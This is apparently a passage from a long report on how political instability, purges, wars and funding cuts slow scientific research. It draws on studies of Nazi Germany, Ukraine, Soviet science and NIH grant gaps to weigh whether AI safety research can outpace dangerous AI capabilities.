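Slow growth is a poor stand-in for political instability. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, Kawoomba, pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy but strongly speed up research with civilian and military uses. Research is such a small part of the economy that almost any other influence can outweigh the effect of growth on it, and Yudkowsky agreed. A fairly mild shock would reverse the order in the race above. If a cold war cut safety work by 10% and sped up capabilities research by 20%, safety would take 11.1 years and dangerous AI would take 10.

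Hard times can also change people's priorities. Another commenter, Yosarian2, argued that short-term survival tends to crowd out long-term thinking during economic stress. Christiano thought people trying to win a war or prevent social collapse would be more willing to run a less safe AI system. Rob Bensinger expected AI research after a catastrophe to be more military and short-sighted, but added that the catastrophe might also make survivors more careful. When a different commenter suggested that economic slowdowns make people more willing to take technological risks, Yudkowsky replied that one could just as easily argue that booms encourage recklessness.

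None of the commenters offered data. But a government that fears defeat has an obvious reason to use a weapon before it is fully tested, so Christiano's point about war doesn't depend on guessing the public mood.

### Passing quickly through a dangerous period

If the world is already dangerous, every extra year of waiting adds risk, which the argument so far has left out. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2020 working paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner described a "time of perils" in which faster growth raises the risk of catastrophe at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and even a short period of stagnation could do lasting harm. He later revised the paper with the economist Philip Trammell.

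The model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) present begins with the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe. In the simplest version, it depends only on the level of technology. The total risk adds up, over every level, the yearly hazard multiplied by the time spent there:

total risk = sum of (hazard per year at each level × years spent at that level)

chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

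Suppose a dangerous stage of technology carries a hazard of 0.5% a year. The world's chance of surviving it is 82% if it takes 40 years to get through, and 90% if it takes 20. Returning to an earlier stage doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

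This works only if the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it can, because people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose as they get richer, so they will pay more for safety. The hazard then follows a Kuznets curve, rising before it falls. In their illustration, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and rises for about 25 years before declining, and humanity's long-run chance of survival is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same calculation, a collapse that set the whole world back ten years would lower it by about 0.6 points.

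Three of the model's limits matter for AI:

- **Everything has to speed up together.** In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology raises the hazard while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Speeding up technology alone can then cut the chance of survival to zero. A crisis that closes safety teams and leaves AI developers untouched creates the same kind of imbalance.
- **Developing a technology may be the risky part.** If every new experiment carries the same danger whenever it happens, speed makes no difference. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, slower is safer.
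- **Governments have to respond sensibly.** In the main results, policymakers strike the best balance between safety and consumption, and a severe and lasting policy failure can reverse the conclusion. A government that polarization has paralysed for years might be exactly such a failure.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) distinguishes the risk of living with AI from the risk of developing it. In its scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, with half of the total risk coming from time spent with dangerous systems and half from making them more capable. If a crisis doubled development time and researchers learned nothing extra in the meantime, the first half would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5%. A shock that slows AI but also stops safety research could therefore be worse than no shock.

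The assumption about governments has drawn the most relevant criticism. Discussing Aschenbrenner's first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries, however rich, spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise treats a lack of coordination as a possible obstacle to reducing the hazard. Another critique, *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, found that equally reasonable assumptions could easily overturn the model's conclusions. One point that survived was that better-off people care more about preserving their future, so a rich society has reason to spend more on preventing catastrophe.

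In the latest revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a reason not to assume that a lost decade would help by providing extra time. But the result doesn't establish whether alignment research will finish before dangerous AI arrives. In the 2024 illustration, the hazard rises for decades before it falls, and the gains from faster growth build up over centuries. If dangerous AI is only 12 years away, the race between it and alignment research would end while the hazard was still rising.

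## Loss of scientists, laboratories and foreign colleagues

The outcome of a race between safety work and capabilities research depends on how much a shock slows each and for how long. Nobody has measured this for safety research. Economists have measured it for physics, chemistry and mathematics, and their best evidence comes from Germany, where universities lost many scientists to a purge in the 1930s and many buildings to bombs in the 1940s. Universities suffered the two losses to different degrees, so economists can separate their effects.

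### The purge and the bombs

On 7 April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law removing Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included university professors. Anyone with one Jewish grandparent counted as Jewish. Scientists who had held their posts since 1914, or had lost a close relative in the First World War, could stay until 1935. After annexing Austria in 1938, the government applied the law there too. By 1940 it had dismissed 15% of the physicists, 14% of the chemists and 19% of the mathematicians at German and Austrian universities. Most of those dismissed emigrated.

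The economist Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, treated the purge as a natural experiment, because it hit some departments hard and missed others entirely. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians, about a tenth of its chemists and none of its physicists. Allied bombing provided a second experiment. The Allies never listed universities as targets, and in 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers came within five miles of their destination, so it was largely a matter of luck which institutes were hit. Waldinger measured the damage mostly from reports that departments wrote at the time to get money and materials for rebuilding.

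He followed 105 departments at 35 universities, at seven dates from 1926 to 1980, and counted their members' papers in leading journals. He used difference-in-differences to compare departments that lost people or buildings with those that did not.

| | Loss of scientists | Loss of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run fall in output after a 10% loss | 0.21 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |
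| Recovery | none by 1980 | by 1961 |
| Papers in leading journals lost by the affected departments | 9,576 from 1933 to 1980 (33.5%) | 1,028 from 1944 to 1980 (5.7%) |

The average department had about ten scientists, so a 10% loss of staff was one person.

The fourfold gap between the effects of losing people and losing buildings is less certain than it appears, because records of bomb damage contained errors, which tend to make an effect look smaller than it was. When Waldinger used a separate set of damage records to correct for this, he found that destroying 10% of a department's buildings lowered its output by 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and 0.11 in 1961, and that departments recovered only by 1970. It is much more certain that losing scientists had the longer-lasting effect. The effect of the dismissals was still present in 1980, and it remained when he excluded Austria and East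 Germany and when he controlled for the local arms industry and the disappearance of a city's Jewish population.

Waldinger calls the recovery from bombing very quick, which is fair for a university, but his data first show it in 1961, 16 years after the war ended. The departments may have caught up much sooner, since he had no data between 1950 and 1961. If dangerous AI were 12 years away, as in the race described earlier, a loss that took 16 years to repair would be as bad as a permanent one.

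The total for the dismissals could also overstate Germany's loss, because the purge may have helped some of the comparison departments. If a gifted young physicist went to Marburg instead of Göttingen, the gap between the two would widen even though German physics had lost nothing. But if the purge made every German university less attractive to foreigners, the comparison would not measure that harm.

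### Why losing the leading scientists did most harm

The dismissed scientists were unusually good. The dismissed physicists made up 15% of their profession but had received 64% of the citations to its recent papers. For mathematicians, the figures were 19% and 61%. Eleven of the dismissed scientists, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger, had won a Nobel Prize or would later win one. Losing a scientist cut a department's output by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, but losing one from the top 5% cut it by 0.7 to 1.6.

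The missing papers of the dismissed scientists explain only a small part of their departments' lost output. They published 1,181 papers in leading journals, about an eighth of the number that Waldinger estimates their departments lost. Waldinger's earlier research found no decline in the work of the colleagues who stayed, even among those who had lost outstanding colleagues. Reduced staff numbers were not the main cause either, since by 1980 the departments were back to normal size and still behind.

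The quality of the people that German departments hired declined. The mathematician David Hilbert had helped bring Max Born to Göttingen, and Born then used his influence to hire the experimental physicist James Franck, who won a Nobel Prize in 1925. In 1933 the government dismissed both Born and Franck, and Göttingen lost much of its ability to attract scientists of their calibre. Departments that had lost good professors also produced weaker doctoral graduates. German universities often hired their own graduates, so these weaker graduates later helped to choose new staff.

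Professors from Breslau and Königsberg, cities that Germany lost in 1945, had to find posts elsewhere, and the depleted departments could have hired the best of them. The departments' output still did not recover, which suggests that they lacked people who could recognize and attract talent.

### Equipment that nobody sells

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, found that some laboratories are harder to replace than Waldinger's results suggest. They identified about a hundred accidents, crimes and natural disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America, leaving out any in which people were hurt. They matched each of the 244 laboratory heads who had lost equipment or materials with a similar scientist at another institution.

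Scientists whose laboratories were damaged published 16% less, and 20 years later they showed no sign of recovery. Colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage were virtually unaffected, as were scientists who lost less than $100,000. The lost equipment, rather than general disruption, therefore probably caused the decline.

How well scientists recovered from losing a laboratory depended mostly on the kind of equipment they lost. In January 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two laboratories that did cancer-related research. The university put the cost at $4 million, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Baruffaldi and Gaessler call such things specialized capital, meaning instruments, animals or samples that scientists make for their own research and that no supplier sells.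 Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again, recovered in about two years, but those who lost specialized capital did not, unless their laboratories were old. Many scientists in old laboratories changed their research topic and recovered, perhaps because the disaster freed them from a line of work that was running out of questions. Baruffaldi and Gaessler caution that heads of older laboratories probably also had more seniority and better connections.

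Their finding doesn't contradict Waldinger's, because he tracked departments and they tracked individuals. If a fire ruins a chemist's career, the university can eventually hire another chemist with a different project, so the department's output can recover even if the chemist's never does.

Scientists who change topics after losing their laboratory may publish as much as before, but this doesn't replace the safety research that the public needed. For example, a laboratory might keep steel samples that have spent twenty years inside a particular reactor, to find out how the reactor vessel is ageing. If the samples burned, the staff could publish just as many papers on another subject, but nobody would know the condition of that vessel.

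AI safety researchers are better off in this respect. Their specialized equipment is mostly software and records of how AI systems behaved, which they can copy to another continent within hours if the company that owns the material allows it.

### Ukraine since 2022

Germany's losses came from a purge and then a war, and Ukraine is the closest modern case to the war. Ganguli and Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021. War had damaged 22 of the country's top 100 universities, but output fell at about the same rate in the damaged and undamaged ones. Ganguli and Waldinger therefore concluded that the loss of people and international ties had so far done more harm than the loss of buildings. One year of data is weak evidence for this, because papers take a long time to appear.

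Estimates of how many scientists left the country differ widely:

- The science ministry estimated that 6,000 of 60,000 researchers had gone, or 10%.
- A survey by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues put the figure at 18.9%.
- Among 535 leading scientists, Ganguli and Waldinger found that 5.4% had published with a foreign affiliation.
- In a registry where researchers keep their own profiles, only 0.2% had changed to a foreign affiliation by October 2022.

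The two lowest figures rely on stated affiliations, so they probably miss many people. The survey's figure could be too high or too low, depending on who chose to answer. Martial law barred men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country, which also held the numbers down. More recently, the deputy science minister, Denys Kurbatov, told the news agency Interfax-Ukraine that 15% to 20% of researchers had stopped doing research in Ukraine and that 8% had moved abroad. By his figures, roughly half or more of the people lost to Ukrainian research had not emigrated.

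Scientists who continued their research had less time for it. Times Higher Education's *Ukraine loses fifth of research capacity after Russian invasion* (2023) reports that de Rassenfosse's team surveyed more than 2,500 scientists in late 2022 and found that average research time had fallen from 13 hours a week to about 10. The team estimated that Ukraine had lost a fifth of its research capacity. That is twice the fall in papers, and the delay in publication could explain the difference.

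It is still unclear how much of this loss is permanent. According to Physics World, one team thought that as many as 7% of Ukraine's researchers might never come back, because they had either settled abroad or given up science. The team also expected some emigrants to return with new skills and contacts. However, Ganguli and Waldinger note that fairly few scholars returned after earlier wars, and that emigrants tend to draw former colleagues abroad too.

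*New Study Explores Publication Activity and Migration Trends of Ukrainian Scholars* (Rozhenok, 2026) describes research on the social sciences and humanities in the first two years of the war. The most productive scholars had mostly stayed at Ukrainian institutions, and many had published more than before. This is evidence against the assumption that the best people leave first, but it may not hold for laboratory scientists, who need more than electricity and an internet connection and whose equipment may have been destroyed.

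### Losing foreign colleagues

The war also cut Ukrainian scientists off from Russians, with whom they had long worked closely. Between 2021 and 2022, the share of Ukraine's international papers that had a Russian co-author fell by more than 40%. The share with co-authors in other parts of Eastern Europe rose by about 6%, so Ukrainians replaced some of the lost partners. These figures can't measure what scientists lose when they no longer hear about work on the other side of a front line.

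The First World War split science into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers led by Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Journals arrived very late, and organizers cancelled conferences or invited only their own side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for supporting their countries' war effort.

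Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used citations to measure how far the First World War cut scientists off from research in the enemy camp. Citations of recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar papers about as often as before, so it seems that most of them hadn't seen the newer ones, and not that they were refusing to cite them out of patriotism.

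Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had depended on foreign research before World War I with scientists who had not. American biochemists had relied on leading work from enemy countries, while American biologists had relied more on leading American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who, like the biochemists, had relied on enemy research also produced less work that led to a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that deaths did not explain the decline. It also remained when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on poison gas.

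Scientists who depended on the best 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who depended on the best 3%. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half. So in a field where a few groups produce most of the important ideas, losing touch with one of them could do more harm than losing touch with dozens of other groups.

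A modern split would probably do less harm to open research, because scientists can read foreign papers online within hours. Iaria and colleagues think the main difficulty today is finding the important papers among millions. But regulators and laboratories rely on relationships with foreign counterparts to share unpublished information, such as a reactor fault or a weakness in an AI system, and a war would cut those contacts first.

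Relations between scientists from opposing countries can recover after a war. Ganguli and Waldinger point out that scientists from the two camps were working together again less than a decade after the First World War, despite millions of deaths and the use of poison gas.

### Scientists in the country that started the war

Russia's scientists lost contacts too. *The academic cost of international conflict* (Sánchez Bachiller, 2025) studied economists in Russia, partly because economics needs no laboratories, so the loss of equipment or research money is less likely to affect the results. The study compared papers that Russia-based authors had published before 2022 with other papers in the same journal issue. After the invasion, the Russian papers received about 6% fewer citations on average. The gap reached about 13% in 2023 and had closed by 2024.

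Citations of economists in Russia from abroad barely changed, while those from within Russia fell by about 40%, so the decline was not mainly due to a foreign boycott. Sánchez Bachiller attributes it to economists in Russia publishing less in international journals and therefore citing each other less. They published about 9% fewer journal papers than similar economists elsewhere.

He argues that they were still producing as much research but had trouble getting it accepted, since their output of working papers and books showed no significant fall. His figures give this weak support. The estimated fall in working papers and books was almost the same size, about 10%, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and total output fell by about 14%. The data are consistent with both rejection by journals and a real drop in research. The difference matters for safety work because scientists whose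 papers are rejected still have knowledge they can use.

Sánchez Bachiller finds that economists who left Russia later produced more than similar colleagues who stayed, but doesn't claim that leaving caused the whole difference. People who could find a job abroad in 2022 probably already had better connections.

### Destroyed or moved

A country is worse off when a scientist dies, leaves research for other work or takes a research job abroad. The last case is very different for the world, because the research can continue. Science is destroyed when nobody does the work any longer, and displaced when the same people do it somewhere else.

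Counts of papers about a country can hide slow growth in research by its own scientists. In *Arab Spring's Impact on Science through the Lens of Scholarly Attention*, Asgari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) searched more than 25 million articles from 2002 to 2019 for mentions of ten countries affected by the uprisings. Research about these countries grew faster than research about the rest of the world. But foreigners accounted for much of the growth in research about Libya, Syria and Yemen, which fell into civil war, and research by those countries' own scientists grew more slowly than elsewhere. Syria and Tunisia lost many researchers to richer and calmer countries, and these emigrants probably produced some of the foreign research about them. Egypt, whose government also fell, kept attracting scholars.

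The topics of papers changed along with their authors. Foreigners wrote mostly social science, especially about the countries at war, while local researchers concentrated more on health and the life sciences. The number of papers about a country can therefore rise while it loses the people who would do work such as testing its water.

Whether displaced scientists add to the world's research depends on the conditions they find when they arrive. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes George Borjas and Kirk Doran's findings on one large migration. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1991, about 30% of them to the United States. They brought theorems and methods that Western mathematicians had never seen, and many got good university posts.

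After the Soviet mathematicians arrived, the output of American mathematicians who worked on the same topics fell far below its earlier trend. The number of research jobs hardly grew, so more of these Americans had to move, sometimes to lower-ranked universities, and many stopped publishing early in their careers. The Soviet mathematicians were able to continue as scientists, but largely by taking the places of others. Their papers made up for most of the lost American output, and the total output of mathematicians in America did not rise substantially.

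German chemists who fled to the United States increased invention there. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) traced 93 chemists whom the Nazis had dismissed, 26 of whom later worked in the United States. They compared patents in the émigrés' technical fields with patents in fields where only other German chemists had been active. After 1933, American inventors took out 31% more patents in the émigrés' fields.

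That estimate would be too high if émigrés had picked fields that were about to boom, and too low if prejudice had kept them out of promising ones. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the fields the dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, which they had not chosen with America in mind. The estimate rose to 71%, which fits historical accounts of discrimination. For example, the chemical company DuPont turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. However, both estimates are based on patents, and the result weakened most when Moser and colleagues allowed for trends in each field that began before the émigrés arrived.

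Most of the gain came from people new to these fields, the majority of whom had never held a patent in any of the fields studied. Established inventors did not become more productive. The émigrés therefore seem to have enlarged the field. Industry was able to hire more chemists, whereas mathematicians competed for limited room in the universities and journals on which they mainly depended. The mathematics study measured papers and the chemistry study measured patents, so the contrast is only suggestive.

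Even the émigré chemists took years to have an effect. The Americans who worked with them became active in their fields mostly after 1940, at least seven years after the first dismissals. A safety field that lost its base in one country might eventually flourish in another, but too late to be useful.

Some kinds of safety work remain more useful than others when scientists move abroad. A method for detecting deception in AI systems is as useful if developed in London as in San Francisco, provided developers adopt it, but an inspector who knows the pipes of one reactor can do little for that reactor from abroad. Some knowledge is more dangerous when the people who have it move abroad, which is why governments worried about where Soviet weapons scientists would go after 1991.

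### A small field with a few leading people

The German and Soviet cases concern large, old disciplines. A safety field may have only a few hundred specialists, and a few of them may supply most of the ideas, so the damage depends heavily on who is lost and how close together the specialists work.

Suppose 100 people work on a safety problem and 5 of them lead it. If a crisis removes 10 people at random, there is a 42% chance that the field loses at least one leader, but less than a 1% chance that it loses three or more. Now suppose all five leaders work in the same city, and a crisis has a 10% chance of emptying it. The expected loss is still half a leader, and the chance of losing any leader is lower, but if the crisis does empty the city, the field loses all five at once. Spreading the leaders out makes small losses more likely and a total loss almost impossible.

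Crises rarely remove scientists at random. The Nazi purge in Germany removed 15% of the country's physicists, who accounted for 64% of citations in the field. A field of 100 people with the same pattern of losses would lose only 15, but those 15 would have produced much of the work the others relied on.

Three things could help a small safety field withstand losses better than German physics did. Its leaders are few enough that a donor or a friendly government could pay for all of them to move with their teams. A young field also recruits many of its people from neighbouring subjects, so it might find new leaders faster than an old university department that relies on its own graduates. Finally, much of the damage to German physics built up over decades of poor hiring, and such slow damage would matter little if the outcome depended on the next ten years. The immediate loss of the leaders'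 work would matter more, as would the time everyone else spent finding visas and housing.

Waldinger warned that it is unclear how much his findings can guide current policy, because science now relies far more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. He thought that destroying equipment in fields that depend on it could do more lasting damage now than in the past.

AI research also depends on expensive data centres full of specialized chips. These chips are generic equipment in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's terms, because a laboratory that loses them can order more. This suggests a fast recovery, provided that manufacturers are still making and shipping chips. If a war stopped production, safety researchers would have to compete for the remaining chips with everyone else, including the developers whose systems they were trying to test.

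## Loss of research money

A government can also lose its scientists by failing to pay them, even if it dismisses nobody and damages no buildings, because they will look for other work. Economists have studied this after the collapse of Soviet science funding after 1991 and during short delays in American research grants.

### The end of Soviet funding

In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about 27% of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America. When the Soviet state collapsed in 1991, public money for science nearly vanished. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, describes scientists who earned $7 a month, 20 cents a month, or nothing for a while. Supplies ran short, and some laboratories lost water and telephone service at times. Soviet institutes had always received block grants from the centre, as *Science in the New Russia* in Issues in Science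 and Technology explains, so most scientists had no other source of money when those grants failed.

By 1993 Russian universities had lost 35% of the researchers they had in 1991, and industrial laboratories had lost 31%. The Academy of Sciences, whose institutes did most of the basic research, had lost only 6.5%. The former Soviet countries also published fewer papers. Ganguli (2014) traced a surge of Russian scientists moving to the United States, which began in the early 1990s and continued for several years. According to Dezhina and Graham (2002), many leading scientists took top posts abroad, while thousands of others left science altogether. The first signs of recovery came around 1999, when the Russian government began to pay more.

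In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years to support science in the former Soviet Union. His foundation began by giving emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time, to more than 26,000 basic scientists. Soros wanted the money paid out quickly, so the foundation gave a grant to every applicant who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988 and met a few conditions on income and time abroad.

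The rule created a natural experiment. Two physicists of the same age in the same city might each have had two papers from 1992 and one older paper. If the older paper appeared in 1988, its author qualified for the grant, but if it appeared in 1987, its author didn't. The two are probably very similar otherwise, so a gap in their later careers is likely to be due to the grant. Ganguli used this method, which economists call regression discontinuity, to compare scientists on either side of the cutoff and found large differences.

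| | Scientists who just missed the grant | Gain from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers each, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers each, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Share still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +40 percentage points |

The effect on staying in science appeared only outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other jobs and fewer other sources of money. In Moscow the grant instead seems to have reduced emigration, cutting the rate by 32 percentage points among scientists who continued to publish. A second grant of $1,000, for the research teams of the best scientists, seems to have helped team leaders move abroad, probably because it kept them productive until they found a foreign post.

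These effects are surprisingly large for a single payment of $500, and the method could exaggerate them. Many scientists who qualified never applied, and the surviving records are incomplete, so crossing the line raised the share with a grant by only about 15 percentage points. To estimate the effect on a recipient, Ganguli had to multiply the difference between the two groups by more than six, which also multiplies any difference unrelated to the grant. She tested for this by repeating the analysis around a false threshold of four papers, which did not affect eligibility, and found no jump there. In the version Ganguli (2017) published six years later, the grants still more than doubled the output of scientists near the line.

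By her rough estimate, the foundation paid about $100 for each extra paper. That figure covers only scientists near the funding cutoff, and the many leading scientists who also received $500 might have published just as much without it. It also reflects the very low salaries of 1993. If a year's salary of $50,000 had the same effect today, each extra paper would cost about $10,000.

### Grants that arrive late

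The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research. Its standard grant, the R01, usually runs for four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory must apply to renew it. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) covers only grants that NIH eventually renewed. About a fifth of them had a gap in funding of more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted less than three months.

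Researchers linked university payrolls to tax and census records, then used difference-in-differences to compare people in laboratories whose funding was interrupted with people in laboratories whose funding continued. In laboratories with only one NIH R01 grant, an interruption raised the share of people with no earnings from any US employer by three percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of the people it pushed out seem to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than peers whose funding continued.

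Delays of a few weeks did the most harm to the next generation of scientists. The share of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers without US earnings rose by 6.1 percentage points, while professors, who have long contracts, kept their jobs. In laboratories with two or more R01 grants, interruptions had no effect on anyone's employment or earnings, because the head of the laboratory could pay salaries from another grant.

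Politics causes some of these delays. Between 1998 and 2018, the later in the year Congress passed the federal budget, the later NIH started paying new and renewed grants. Grants in the middle of their term showed no such pattern. Budget disputes therefore mostly hurt laboratories whose grants expire that year. A laboratory with only one grant can lose staff because of a dispute that Congress settles within weeks.

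### A short gap and a long one

Tham and colleagues found that funding gaps of more than 90 days were no more harmful than gaps of 30 to 90 days. Staff start looking for work when the money stops, or sooner. One university's union contract required laboratory heads to warn their staff six months in advance if they had not secured funding. One laboratory head remembered a technician who had already taken a new job when the renewal came through, so even full payment could not undo the loss.

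Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, found that laboratories whose funding was interrupted cut their spending by half over about 15 months, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Most of the cut was in payments to employees.

A bridge grant has to arrive in those first weeks to keep a team together. Tham and colleagues report that the typical laboratory with a single R01 paid about $13,900 a month in wages, so covering a three-month gap would cost about $42,000. Universities offer bridge money, but laboratory heads interviewed for the study said the amounts were too small to keep people, and a grants administrator said universities preferred to pay for one-off purchases such as equipment.

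In the United States, though, a bridge grant costs far more than Soros's $500. His grants could work at that price because salaries had collapsed and scientists had almost nowhere else to turn. The American laboratories had about seven people each, so a three-point effect means that roughly five interruptions push out one person. Bridging all five would cost about $200,000. A funder also can't know in advance which grants NIH will renew, and only about a fifth of renewal applications succeed in a given year. Paying every applicant for three months would raise the cost about fivefold, to roughly $1 million for each person kept, though the money would also buy three months of research from everyone else in those laboratories.

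Gillen, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators*, followed almost 40,000 researchers and found that gaps in their NIH funding typically lasted two to three years. A one-off payment can't keep a laboratory running for that long. Researchers with more NIH money had fewer and shorter gaps.

### When a whole field loses its funding

Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied larger cuts, in 61 federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later returned to its old level. On average, funding fell by about half in the year of the cut and recovered in less than three years. They compared about 1,300 university researchers who had depended on those programmes with 16,700 whose programmes never had such a cut.

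Funding for the fields recovered within three years, but the affected researchers' own federal funding fell by 28% and stayed down. Some could wait and reapply when the money came back, but others lost their students or turned to companies for support. Their publications fell by about 15%, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited. The publication figure is less certain than the others because the match to publications covers only biomedical papers and the yearly estimates are noisy. The researchers also became about 30% less likely to work at a university.

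By contrast, the chance that a researcher would be an inventor on a patent in a given year roughly doubled, from a low base of 0.23%, but the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. Companies had replaced part of the lost money. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, so the researchers' total funding fell by only 14%. Of the patents that went to private owners, more than 40% went to the company that had paid for the research, compared with the 1.6% expected if ownership were random. Industry research contracts typically give the sponsor broad rights over the results, whereas federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish and to start companies.

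A lasting cut does more damage than a temporary one because the country also trains fewer scientists. In the late 1960s the US Department of Defense was a major funder of university research, but under political pressure its funding fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Gross finds in *Retreating from Science* that the number of university scientists, the number of new PhDs and research output all declined afterwards. Young scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defence patents based on science first increased and then fell over the long run, so the cuts might have looked successful in the first few years to anyone judging by patents alone.

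### Drugs that depended on weaker grants

Another way to measure the harm from a cut is to ask which past research would have gone unfunded. The economist Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues did this for medicine, in a study that Clancy, one of the co-authors, summarizes in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*. They ranked NIH awards from 1980 to 2007 by expert reviewers' scores and marked the bottom 40% as grants that a smaller budget would have eliminated. According to Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025), they compared these grants with the patents behind 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023.

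MIT News reports that more than half of the drugs had a connection to research that the smaller budget would probably have cut. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* lists the leukaemia drug Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada among them. This doesn't mean that more than half of the drugs would not exist. Suppose a drug drew on three NIH-funded findings, and each had a 40% chance of coming from a grant in the bottom group. The chance that at least one did is 78% (1 − 0.6³), and the drug would then count as connected even if its inventors could have managed without that finding or another funder would have paid for it. But patents leave out much of what a grant provides, such as the training of the people who later made the drug.

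The result is better evidence that reviewers can't reliably pick out the grants that will matter. A government that cuts 40% of a research budget by dropping the proposals rated weakest will lose some findings that would have been useful, and it will learn which ones only decades later, if at all.

### What the United States proposed in 2025 and what it enacted

The 40% figure in that study comes from a Trump administration proposal. The administration asked Congress to cut the NIH budget from roughly $48 billion in 2025 to about $27 billion in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). Other science agencies faced proposed cuts of a similar size. The figures for them below come from *Science Funding for FY26 Secured* (bwebster, 2026), an American Geophysical Union post.

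| Budget, billions of dollars | 2025 | Proposed for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | about 48 | about 27 | up about 1% |
| National Science Foundation | 9.06 | 3.90 | 8.75 |
| NASA science | 7.33 | 3.90 | 7.25 |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | 8.24 | 7.09 | 8.40 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, science and technology | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

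Congress rejected almost all of the proposed cuts. President Trump signed the spending laws in January and February 2026, and STM's *NIH and most science agencies funded for FY2026* reports a small increase for NIH. Among the agencies in the table, the National Science Foundation had the largest cut, at 3.4%. Basic research funding at the Defense Department fell by 4% to 5%, depending on how it is counted.

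The administration could do more by itself, because it decides when agencies pay out money and which grants they cancel. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counts more than 3,800 grants from the two largest science funders that the government terminated or froze that year, with about $3 billion unspent. Many concerned subjects the administration opposed, such as diversity programmes. Counts differ widely because some grants were later restored. Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) puts the number of NIH grants still listed as terminated in April 2026 at 1,392, with $539 million unspent. Even the lower count is far above the earlier rate. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson of the Supreme Court wrote in a dissent that NIH had ended fewer than six grants midway in the 13 years before January 2025.

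Judges and auditors stopped part of this. In August 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the health department had broken the law by withholding NIH money. Courts blocked a rule that would have capped NIH's payments for universities' overheads at 15%, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. AIP's *The Week of Nov 24, 2025* (2025) reports that a judge temporarily stopped the administration from fining the University of California or cutting its federal funding. But the same newsletter describes new NIH guidance under which the agency may cancel any award it made after 1 October 2025 if the project no longer fits its priorities, so researchers who got their grants back still can't be sure of keeping them.

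### The same budget and fewer grants

Congress restored the money for 2026, but in May science advocates complained that the administration was still holding it back, as Riddle reported in *The Trump administration is finding new ways to withhold federal funding* (2026). Final accounts in the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) show that NIH spent its full grant budget in both 2025 and 2026, but the number of awards fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to just under 58,500 in 2025 and about 56,600 in 2026.

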